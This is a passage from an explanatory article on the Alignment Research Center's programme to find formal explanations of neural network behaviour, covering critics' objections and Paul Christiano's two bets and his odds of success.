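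These answers make the programme easier to test, because a chess network involves no data from the outside world, so ARC could not blame such data if it failed to explain one. Christiano accepts that they also make the programme more ambitious, because ARC now has to explain everything in a pure computation. ARC still has only a plan for handling real data, and has worked on it much less.

Another critic questions whether independence is the right foundation. He argues that trained networks probably have special kinds of structure that nobody yet understands, and that a theory should come from studying them. He asks what independence assumption would suit the part of an image classifier that recognises the texture of a cat's fur, and says that ARC has not offered even a guess. An ARC researcher replied that ARC is not firmly committed to one form of explanation and has moved towards less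 specific assumptions over time.

### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says he thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and that he regards ARC's approach as the most promising single backup.

In Christiano's account, success depends mainly on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. When a simulation or a calculation with prime numbers has given a surprising result, people have essentially always found reasons, eventually, that roughly predict it. Machine learning is the exception so far. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how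 the model works. Christiano believes that such a model is more complex than other computations but not different in kind.

The second bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of patterns by hand and have usually explained them by hand too. Training finds far more complicated patterns automatically, and ARC hopes that a similar search could find the explanations. Christiano puts the chance of this below 50%. The record of mathematics is weaker evidence for networks, because a single explanation has sometimes taken many people centuries, and ARC needs one for a whole network in about the time that training takes.

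Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot. The former ARC researcher, who had heard colleagues give odds of 10–20%, thinks those odds are much too high. Christiano thinks a 10% chance makes the attempt worthwhile, partly because the plan is now specific enough that failure would be easy to see. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that it will find out within six to 12 months.
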